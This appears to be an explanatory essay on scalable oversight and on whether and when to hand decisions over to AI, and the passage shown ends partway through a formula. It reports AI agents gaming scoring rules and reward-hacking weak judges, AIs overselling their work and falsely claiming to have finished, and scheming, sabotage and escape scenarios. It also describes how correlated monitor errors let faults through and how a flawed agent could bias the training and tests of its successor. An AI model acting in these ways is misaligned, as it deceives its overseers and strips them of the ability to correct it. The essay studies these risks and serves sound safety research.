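Debate did less for AI judges. In one comparison it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges didn't help significantly either. These models were already far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to automate the judging because people can't sit through a debate about every action of tens of thousands of agents. People could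 judge a sample, and developers could train AI on their verdicts.

Debate may be more useful for training AI than for settling individual questions. An AI trained to please a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Without a critic, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic argued against each solution.

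The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. The steadier judging probably matters more than those two points. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so if it soon starts to fall, they would end up with a worse model that gets higher scores. But the DeepMind team had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right.

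### A weak supervisor and a strong student

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach and had a weak AI train a strong one, as a stand-in for people training an AI more capable than themselves. Suppose a small model sorts customer reviews into pleased and displeased, but often misreads sarcasm. Developers use its labels, mistakes included, to train a much larger model. At worst, the large model learns to misread sarcasm too. But it may already understand sarcasm from its earlier training. If it can infer the task from most of the labels, it can sort the sarcastic reviews correctly and outperform the small model.

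Researchers score this by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student trained by the weak teacher − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 81% with the teacher's labels but would have reached 90% with correct ones, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or 70% of the gap.

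Anthropic's agents worked on this problem in the April 2026 experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, each from a different rough starting point, and shared results and code through a forum. When the agents had no assigned starting points, they settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, but still did almost three times as well as the people.

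The methods carried over better to mathematics than to programming. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on programming. The runner-up recovered 75% on mathematics but made programming performance worse. When the researchers applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, the model's score rose by half a point, which could be noise. This was a weak test, because they tried only one idea with a simple way of scoring.

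People wrote the scoring rules, but some agents got around them, helped by unlimited submissions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that noticed the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but they hadn't predicted any of the tricks. If people hand over the experiments to AI, somebody still has to inspect how the agents got their results.

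A deeper difficulty in applying the result to AI that exceeds people is that the score depends on knowing how well the strong model would do with correct answers. Once an AI is better at a task than anyone, nobody may have those answers, and without them nobody could tell whether a training method had closed 97% of the gap or 20%. Developers would have to trust that a method that worked on measurable problems also works where they can't check the results.

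A follow-up in August shows the same strengths and limits more clearly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, and the improvements held up on a test the agents had never seen. However, each researcher had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents could revise theirs for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems such as scalable oversight itself, where flawed human judgement could let an agent's errors through.

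### How oversight fares as the gap grows

A supervision method that works when the AI is slightly ahead of its supervisor may fail when the AI is far ahead. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by setting overseer models against stronger opponents in four games: the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer; debate; finding sabotage in computer code; and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from the company that built it.

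They used the Elo system, which rates chess players. If an opponent is rated D points higher at a game, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player's chance of winning is 50% against an opponent with the same rating, 24% against one rated 200 points higher and 9% against one rated 400 points higher. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. With a 400-point gap there, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. General ability doesn't translate equally into skill at each game, so the overseer's chances differ between games.

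At that gap, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in finding sabotage and 9.4% in the escape role-play. Their estimate for Debate is 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

These estimates already allow for help from models in between. A trusted model could supervise one slightly stronger than itself, which would then supervise a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, and the chain helps only if judging work is easier than doing it. Suppose the total gap is 400 points. If the task favours neither side, direct oversight works 9% of the time. With one model halfway, each step works 24% of the time, so both work only 6% of the time. If the overseer's side of the task is easier by 400 points, direct oversight works 50% of the time. The two smaller steps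 then each work 76% of the time, so both work 58% of the time.

Oversight would also have to succeed for each new generation of AI. If it had a 90% chance of success each time, the chance of succeeding seven times in a row would be 48%. This matters most if a single failure would be permanent, as some people fear.

The researchers told the models to play the deceiver, the games were crude, and the estimates for chains come from fitted lines rather than observed runs, so the percentages aren't a forecast for real AI companies. The differences between games are more informative. In debate, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained almost nothing, but in the sabotage game extra ability helped the attacker more. Organisations should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

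### Shared blind spots

Supervision by AI may fail if the monitor makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks. When the two agree, nothing prompts a person to look, even if both are wrong. AI monitors can fail in other ways too, so no organisation should depend on one alone.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. If the models individually accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

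p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%. The second model still catches most of the first one's errors, but it misses nearly four times as many as it would if the errors were independent.

In tests of 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of roughly this size. In some comparisons, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Using a checker from a different developer reduced the correlation, in one set of tests from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that got past both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models' judgements. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related.

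Adding more checkers doesn't help much either. Under a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, so they count as about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as less than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on about 5% of the questions, which would almost never happen with independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found even higher correlations, between 0.66 and 0.97, in panels made up of copies of one model.

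As AI improves, AI supervisors may share more of the mistakes of the models they check. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model above a larger, more accurate Llama model. When weaker models trained stronger ones, the stronger models improved most if they differed from their teachers. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared errors could fall even as the remaining ones overlap more.

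People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both have made the same error. The test gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, but it misses any case in which both models confidently pick the same wrong side.

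### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the best case for supervising work that people couldn't do themselves. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or why, so it doesn't share an AI's blind spots. Even an AI far cleverer than any mathematician can't get an invalid step past a correctly built checker, and people can know that a proof is valid without understanding it.

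When AI supervises other AI, people still have the important job of checking that a result means what it is said to mean. In autumn 2026 OpenAI produced a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Five experts spent part of November comparing the proof's formal definitions and statements with the ones that physicists and mathematicians normally use. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

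The formal theorem that OpenAI offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, a failure that a proof checker cannot detect.

The same gap can occur in everyday software. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts waiting patients by urgency, and asks an AI to prove that the list is always in order. A program that returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the checker will accept it. The hospital also needed to require that every waiting patient appear on the list. Someone who couldn't have written the program might notice the omission, but only by thinking about what the hospital needs.

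Reading a statement is much less work than reading a long proof, so people can supervise far more this way. The method extends to any requirement that people can write down exactly. For example, engineers might prove that a drug pump never exceeds its programmed dose, but they can't use this method to prove that a doctor chose the right dose for the patient.

### Work with no answer key

Most careful monitoring has no proof checker, but some of it can be checked against later results. A screening clinic eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed, and an airline learns whether a repair held. People can use these results to evaluate both the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it.

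Strategy and policy offer much less feedback. Suppose an AI advises a town to build a flood barrier instead of moving 400 households to higher ground. A critic can check the rainfall records and the cost of concrete. But the flood that would test the advice may not come for 50 years, and even then the town will never see what would have happened under the other plan. The records also can't determine how much a neighbourhood's survival is worth compared with a lower risk of drowning. That is an ethical question, and the town may never have an agreed answer to check the advice against, because its people disagree about what would count as a good result.

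The experiments on scalable oversight provide little evidence about such decisions. Researchers mostly used mathematics, code, puzzles and factual questions because they needed correct answers to check whether the oversight worked. Kenton and colleagues point out that an AI judge is unnecessary where such answers exist, and they list open-ended research and trade-offs between values among the tasks that do need one. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their findings carry over to work that programs can't verify, but they haven't tested this. Anthropic hopes that better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones could eventually be used to train AI to evaluate these "fuzzier" problems, but even its best method so far was only half as effective in programming as in mathematics.

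Supporters can reply that people can check parts of most hard decisions. The town could have AI critics test each factual claim in the flood plan, hold a debate over the disputed forecasts, and let the residents weigh what remains. That would be better than handing them a 500-page report. It works less well when every part of a plan depends on judgement, such as a government's response to a rival's military build-up. A debate could give ministers the best case for each option, but the result would only show which side they found more persuasive. For such decisions, some people would eventually rely on an AI's own judgement, provided they had come to trust it on work they could check.

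## The case for a deliberate handover to AI that has earned trust

Some AI safety researchers expect people to lose the ability to check advanced AI, even with other AI helping them. Checking would become too slow to keep up with the work and too weak to stop a very capable system that meant harm. AI companies would then rely on AI's judgement whether or not anyone had decided they should. These researchers want people to decide deliberately which AI to rely on, when to start and what evidence to demand first. They write mostly about relying on AI to manage the development of still more powerful AI.

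### Researchers who want to replace themselves

In February 2025 Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote that his goal was to put himself out of a job. He imagined a company whose agents finish 10,000 research tasks a day, each worth four hours of a person's time. A person approving them over an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. That person would nominally oversee the agents but couldn't tell whether they were faking their safety results. Clymer would say that this company has already made the handover, because its agents do most of the research and human oversight no longer has much effect on safety.

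He thinks safety researchers should prepare for that moment instead of working out how to align a superintelligence themselves. A system about as capable as a human expert is easier to test than one far beyond any expert, and a system that passed could do the remaining research. If it worked ten times as fast as people, it would do five years of research in six months. It could also study the more advanced models directly, while researchers today have to guess what those models will be like.

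Human overseers make mistakes, leak secrets and might even collude with a misaligned AI, so Clymer argues that a company should hand their job to AI once it would do the job more safely. The AI has to match top experts at the skills that matter for safety and behave as well on the job as it did in tests. Clymer expects the second condition to be harder to establish. But an AI could meet both and still fail if even the best people would probably fail at the job, so meeting them doesn't settle whether anyone should attempt it.

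### Wisdom on work that nobody can check

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes the qualities an AI would need before people deferred to it. He studies how to get safe work out of AI that might be untrustworthy. By deference he means letting AI do virtually all the work of building its successors, dealing with outside dangers such as a rival's rogue AI, and making the strategic decisions. People would still decide long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth. The AI would stay honest with an agreed group of people, follow their orders and let them change it or shut it down.

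The AI must not be scheming, that is, secretly working towards its own ends while appearing to cooperate. It must also show good judgement and make a real effort on work that nobody can check. For example, it might have to decide whether to spend three months making its successor safer or build it now because a rival is catching up. An honest AI that excels at programming could still be bad at such decisions. Greenblatt thinks that if companies carry on as they are, slightly more of the danger comes from poor judgement, weak skills or half-hearted effort than from scheming. For a careful company with months to spare, he thinks most of the remaining danger comes from scheming.

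He would accept AI agents whose judgement is as good as that of leading human experts, even though those experts disagree. He names four people whose judgement would probably be good enough, including Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Nate Soares, a prominent opponent of building superintelligence. He thinks evidence will settle many of their disputes, and a large population of agents can pursue several strategies at once. Worse judgement within that range might make the work five times slower without making it much more dangerous. He adds that human researchers doing the work would have the same disagreements. The agents would also have to maintain their judgement while many thousands of copies did the equivalent of a decade or two of work.

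Greenblatt would hand over to an AI only slightly more capable than the minimum the job requires. He expects more capable systems to be more likely to scheme, and their work is harder for people to oversee. Extra ability may also save little time. Suppose people need four months to prepare the handover, and the AI then does work that would take people 20 months. An AI 20 times as fast as people would finish that work in a month, and one 500 times as fast would finish in little more than a day, so the faster AI would shorten the whole process only from five months to about four. That is a small benefit for a higher chance of scheming, though the benefit would be larger if the AI had much more work to do.

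This plan needs an AI that is good enough for the job but not yet overwhelmingly powerful, and there may never be one. The job might require learning from a few examples as efficiently as a top expert does. An AI that could do that and also train on far more material than anyone reads in a lifetime might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. Greenblatt guesses that the job doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident.

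### A start good enough to improve itself

The first AI is unlikely to be perfect, so the plan relies on it to improve its successors. This works if the first AI is in what Greenblatt calls the "Basin of Good Deference", meaning it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make the next AI more so without causing a catastrophe on the way. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but falls out after a large one.

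Small differences between generations would compound. If each AI passes on 80% of its faults to its successor, about a tenth of the original faults remain after ten generations. If each generation instead makes the faults 20% worse, they become about six times as bad. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he doesn't know how hard it is to get into.

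Staying in the basin takes extra work, such as improving the AI's judgement and checking its successors. Greenblatt calls this the "deference-goodness tax" and measures it as a percentage of the work put into making AI more capable. Suppose a company needs four months of work on capability to become safe from its rivals. With a tax of 50%, it needs six months. A rival that skips the extra work needs only four, so the company must start two months ahead. With a tax of 1,000%, it needs 44 months and a 40-month lead. Greenblatt thinks a negligible tax and a 1,000% tax are both possible. The AI could reduce the lead the company needs by negotiating with rivals, giving them its safety methods, or persuading governments to slow them down.

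He puts the chance that the AI would manage these dangers at ">90%?" with a lead of perhaps a month. The estimate applies only after a good start, and he assumes that somebody has separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make the tests misleading. The odds of the whole plan succeeding are much worse. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan that Greenblatt helped to write for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. It warns that a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome", even if the company follows the plan.

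The two judgements are compatible. If the chance of a good start were 40%, and the handover always failed without one, a 90% chance of success after a good start would mean only a 36% chance of success overall. So even someone who shares Greenblatt's optimism about the later stages has good reason to worry about the first.

### How long to prepare

Preparation makes a handover safer, but in the meantime a competitor may build a dangerous AI or thieves may steal the company's own. Greenblatt would weigh the benefit of more preparation against the benefit of giving the AI more time. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can favour an early handover. Suppose that handing over today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that this risk halves with every three months of preparation. Outside dangers add two percentage points for each month that people wait. After t months, the total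 risk in percentage points is roughly:

20 × 2^(−t/3) + 2t

| Months of preparation | Handover risk | Total if outside risk adds 2 points a month | Total if it adds half a point a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 16% | 11.5% |
| 6 | 5% | 17% | 8% |
| 9 | 2.5% | 20.5% | 7% |
| 12 | 1.25% | 25.25% | 7.25% |

If outside dangers add two percentage points of risk a month, total risk is lowest, at about 16%, after about 3.6 months of preparation. If they add half a point a month, the minimum is about 7%, after about 9.6 months. In both cases the company should stop preparing when another month would add more risk than it removes. If outside dangers added more than about 4.6 points a month, it should hand over at once.

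The result holds only if the AI can deal with the outside dangers once it is in charge. If those dangers would continue at the same rate after the handover, the company would gain nothing by hurrying and should keep preparing. The calculation also leaves out any hidden flaw that preparation can't remove. A fixed 10-point risk of scheming, for example, would leave the best date unchanged but raise the lowest total risk from 16% to 26%. People might then prefer not to hand over at all.

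Slower progress in preparation can make an earlier handover look better. If the handover risk halved only every six months, and outside risk added two percentage points a month, the least bad time to hand over in a race would be after about five weeks. The total risk would still be terrible, at nearly 20%. By the same logic, Greenblatt thinks that with very little time left, it could make sense to defer even to an AI that is probably scheming, if the alternatives are worse.

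In this example, reducing the outside risk helps more than choosing the right handover date. When the outside risk is two percentage points a month, perfect timing lowers the total risk from 20% to 16%. Slowing the outside risk to half a point a month, and using the extra time to prepare, lowers the total further, to 7%.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

The AI Futures Project doubts that the people in charge will time the handover well. *Types of Handoff to AIs* says they will probably be too early in letting AI gain the ability to do great harm and too late in letting it make decisions. For example, a company might let superhuman AI run its own data centres and improve itself, which would give the AI the means to seize power, but still insist that a committee approve every step of its plan to defend the public against engineered viruses. The essay calls such a period the "worst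 of both worlds", because the company would have accepted most of the danger and turned down much of the benefit.

Greenblatt gives two plausible reasons for this. Deferring to AI sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model, so companies may train one while denying that they are deferring to AI. Their leaders may also not want an adviser that tells them they are being reckless. He imagines a leader who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence with a 30% chance of AI takeover to a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. Such a person would presumably ignore an AI that advised slowing down, and the company would lose much of the benefit of deferring to it.

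*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* reports the roadmap's prediction that most companies won't choose when to hand over. They will keep improving their AI until people are too slow to follow what it is doing, and by then they will have handed over in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic already resemble this in some ways, since people review only a tiny share of their agents' activity, though senior staff still approve releases. But the prediction is about AI that could take over if it tried, so today's companies aren't a test of it.

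The AI Futures Project isn't confident in its prediction. It concedes that it might make sense for people to keep making the decisions for longer, because even an honest AI may not share their goals. Somebody with that worry would call the delay prudent, even if it slowed progress on cures or defences.

### Better decisions or human ones

Greenblatt sees deferring to AI as a way to get through a dangerous period with people still in charge of the long-run future. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI should permanently take over most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. The blogger wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, but it does not represent Forethought's position.

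Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. The argument also draws on the view that a way of making decisions should be judged by how good the decisions are, not by whether everybody had a say. Voters already hand power to representatives, and wise AI might use that power better. Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog would require strong evidence that the AI wasn't scheming. The AI would also have to be good at philosophy, stable in its aims and open to changing its values for good reasons. It should have run something smaller well, such as a company, and then spent a period advising people on major decisions.

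Much of the argument depends on how bad moral mistakes could be. On one theory, adding a happy person always makes the world better, but on another it does so only if that person's life is good enough. A future with vast numbers of people whose lives were barely worth living could be ideal by the first theory and actively bad by the second. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people will settle such questions by themselves, or act on the right answer if an AI gives it to them.

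The case for trusting AI with moral questions is much harder to make than the case for trusting an accurate scan reader, because there is no established theory of population ethics to check its answers against. If most people still rejected an AI's moral conclusion after hearing its reasons, the AI might have understood something they had missed, or it might have made a mistake. The essay proposes, as one test, asking professional philosophers whether AI is better at philosophy than the best people, but this relies on the human judgement that the AI is supposed to surpass.

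Greenblatt's version seems safer to me, because people who stay in charge can still adopt an AI's moral conclusions later. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that people may never do so. Bentham's Bulldog also worries that steps to prevent a handover now make a good one less likely later.

A handover might also be temporary. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI could return decisions to people once it had ended the emergency, or if it concluded that the handover had been a mistake. The AI might even slow AI development, because it could be better than people at negotiating with rivals. The essay therefore recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place. That is sensible, but people are less secure if they can regain authority only when an AI agrees than if they can take it back themselves.

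### Work that only looks sound

Greenblatt also gives evidence against relying on current AI. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. They do this mostly on large, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and a handover would mostly involve such tasks. Critics call the result "slop", meaning work that is hard to tell from good work because its faults are subtle. A company could produce a large amount of safety research like this and believe that it was nearly ready to hand over.

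Customers also dislike slop, so AI companies have a commercial reason to reduce it, and Greenblatt expects this to solve a fair part of the problem. But companies earn little from improving an AI's judgement on questions whose answers take years to emerge, and a scheming AI could please customers at least as well as an honest one. So market pressure does the least to improve the abilities and motives that matter most for deference.

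AI might speed up safety research long before anyone could defer to it. One participant in the discussion of Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* (2025) suggests that agents able to do week-long experiments, but with no interesting ideas of their own, could make some safety work five to ten times faster. Another replies that such experiments would have to make up more than 90% of the work, and doubts that so much alignment work is routine. By Amdahl's law, even agents that finished their share instantly would need to do 80% of the work for a fivefold speedup and 90% for a tenfold one.

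### Training what people cannot judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two researchers who think alignment is very difficult, raise a more basic problem that Clymer sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves. If they reward answers that seem right, the AI will learn to repeat their mistakes persuasively. Suppose doctors wrongly believe that stress causes a disease, and they train an AI by rewarding explanations they find convincing. The AI could become very good at arguing that stress is the cause and never look for the bacterium responsible.

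Clymer proposes rewarding an AI for how it changes its mind instead of for the conclusion it reaches. Graders would check whether it noticed the important uncertainties and responded sensibly to new evidence. They would mostly use questions they had no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid questions like whether guns should be legal. The doctors in the example might not suspect a bacterium, but they could reward an AI for noticing that antibiotics helped some patients. Clymer would then hide recent research from the AI and see whether it could rediscover the main results.

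He would also train several AI systems in slightly different ways and have them debate important questions, such as whether to release a model. They could have some bias, as long as they reached better conclusions than people would without them.

This is a good answer where people can recognise sound reasoning without knowing its conclusion. It is less convincing for AI strategy, because experts who disagree about the conclusions often disagree about what counts as good evidence too. Clymer accepts that his method fails if the AI is seriously misaligned, since such an AI could imitate careful reasoning to get high marks while people were grading it. He hopes that AI systems without serious misalignment would monitor and correct one another as their work became too complex for people to grade.

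One critic replies that there are many possibilities between honest effort and deliberate deception. An AI might have no settled aims, or aims that change with its surroundings, and a group of such systems might not correct one another in the way people want. Clymer points out that people have the same weaknesses, yet human institutions often improve over time. But people have thousands of years' experience of how other people go wrong, and very little experience of how AI systems change over years of unsupervised work.

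### The argument from haste

The calculation for an early handover treats the outside risk as fixed, but much of each company's outside risk comes from the other companies. A company that says it must hand over early because its rivals will gives them the same reason to hurry. With the invented numbers above, two companies that each hurried for fear of the other would hand over after 3.6 months, at a risk of 16%. If they could agree to slow down, and this reduced the outside risk to half a percentage point a month, each could prepare for more than nine months and face a risk of 7%.

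Most of the people who make the argument would agree. Greenblatt says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be far better. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, it would arrive in 2030 if they didn't intervene. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. These researchers therefore treat a hurried handover as a fallback, which they can reasonably plan for while trying to avoid it.

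Still, a fallback can make a race look more acceptable. An executive who wants to press ahead can cite the safety plan and leave out its authors' warning that it would probably fail. The roadmap also includes an option for a leading company to drop out of the race. The company would stop making its AI more capable, let others overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that it shares. The authors doubt that any chief executive would agree to this, though they think it may look obviously right in hindsight. Rivals also might not use the research.

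The AI Futures Project's plan would still include a handover to AI after a delay. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors writes that by its late stages "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", and admits that making them good enough at philosophy may be very difficult. These researchers want more time mainly to prepare a better handover, while other people would use it to decide whether to hand over at all.

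## The case for slowing or refusing the handover

People who want to slow or refuse the handover worry that many sensible decisions could together remove most human influence over taxes, armed force, news and money within a few years, without anyone deciding whether that should happen. A tax office might let AI decide appeals to clear its backlog, and an army might let AI guard its bases to free thousands of soldiers for other work. Each could correctly find that its AI made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. By the time people notice the combined effect, they may have too little influence left to reverse it.

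An AI's good record in each job therefore doesn't remove the worry that people could lose control for good. Those who hold this worry describe several ways it could happen, including some in which nothing is wrong with the AI.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why governments and companies serve people as well as they do. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, and the institutions also depend on people. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its decisions, so it has reasons to keep them healthy and educated even if its leaders don't care about them. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

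If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes companies and governments to use it, and their need for people fades. Deliberate forms of control, such as strikes, also weaken, because people whom nobody employs have no work to withhold. Institutions then follow whatever incentives remain, including ones that were always bad for people, and AI helps them do so more efficiently. The damage also spreads to politics, since a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it. Eventually, people don't have enough resources to change course, and perhaps not enough to live on.

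A hypothetical example shows how the incentive fades. A school system costs 10 billion a year and eventually adds 15 billion to tax revenue, because educated workers earn more. Even a government that cared only about money would pay for it. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work and schooling adds only 1.5 billion, that government loses 8.5 billion a year on schools. The schools would then stay open only if voters or officials insisted on them for reasons other than money.

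Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they can ignore everybody else. The comparison is useful but doesn't settle much. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before the money arrived. Pensioners in many democracies also do little paid work and still receive generous public support, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that the police and army still consist of people. There is no known example of a democracy in which most citizens could withhold only their votes.

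Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI and sharing out the money would only shift the problem, because people would lose their economic influence over the state and come to depend on it for income. They would have to trust the government to keep paying them.

None of this requires an AI to disobey. The tax office's AI could apply the law correctly, and a company's AI could pursue the profits its shareholders asked for. People might even be richer, at least for a while, but have less say over what the economy produced.

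Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests at machine speed. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more from evading a limit that sacrifices more value. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

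### A society that can't do the work itself

Writers on AI risk use "enfeeblement" to mean a society's loss of the ability to run itself without machines. It can begin before AI is good enough to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues note that students and employers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, which makes the replacement more necessary.

Rebuilding a profession is slow. A country might have 3,000 radiologists whose careers last 30 years, so 100 retire each year. If nobody new qualifies, 2,000 remain after ten years. If the government then decides to train radiologists again, and training takes 12 years, the first new ones start work in year 22. By then only 800 of the original radiologists are left, and they have to teach the newcomers as well as read the scans.

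Losing a skill matters more when people need it to judge whether an AI is working. Societies often lose other skills, such as shoeing horses, without much harm. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an employee of the company describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A company can survive such days while some of its staff still understand the system. If nobody in a country understood its power grid or tax system, people would have to ask the AI what had gone wrong.

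### Leaders whose orders nobody refuses

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers into parliament. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and had not done so. Within about three hours of the declaration, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the public. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) argues that AI could remove this safeguard. If AI systems do those jobs and obey whoever is at the top, the leader no longer has to persuade anybody.

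Suppose a plot needs ten commanders and each has an 80% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If AI that always obeys replaces nine of them, the chance rises to 80%. These figures are only an illustration, because a real plotter would choose loyal commanders and one refusal might encourage others. But they show why many human consciences can protect a country even if each is unreliable.

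Davidson and his co-authors also describe other routes. An insider at an AI company could train a model to secretly serve one person, and that loyalty might survive when the army or the civil service adopted the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, find weaknesses in other people's computers or win over the public. Neither route depends on replacing soldiers, so a rule that kept people in the army wouldn't block them.

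Governments have reasons to take the risk anyway. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials don't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience, all of which will appeal to a government that values control. The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* include building AI that follows the law and refuses to help with coups, inspecting AI for secret loyalties, and preventing any one person from controlling the most capable systems.

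These remedies are hard to reconcile with the demand that people always be able to overrule AI. An AI that refuses an illegal order takes the final decision on that order away from a person. It would also have to judge what was legal during a crisis, when even lawyers disagree. Requiring approval from several independent people or institutions seems safer, because the AI then doesn't have to decide alone which of them is the lawful authority.

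### A flawed AI that builds its successor

Pistillo and colleagues describe a danger inside AI companies that they call a "misalignment cycle". It starts when a company unknowingly gives research work to an agent whose aims differ from those its developers intended. The agent helps choose the next model's training data or score that model's answers, and it could bias either so that the new model shares the agent's aims. It also helps test the new model, and could weaken the tests that would reveal those aims. The company sees good results and puts the new model to work. That model is more capable, may get wider permissions, and in turn helps build the next one.

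No one has demonstrated a whole cycle. But companies already let agents generate test material and analyse the results, and standard tests have failed to distinguish a deliberately misaligned model from ordinary ones. A flaw might also spread without any AI planning it, because AI judges tend to favour models like themselves.

The danger depends heavily on who does the testing. Let a be the chance that a sound line of models picks up a hidden flaw in any generation, and r the chance that developers find and repair an existing flaw. Over many generations, the share of models with a flaw settles at:

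a / (a + r)

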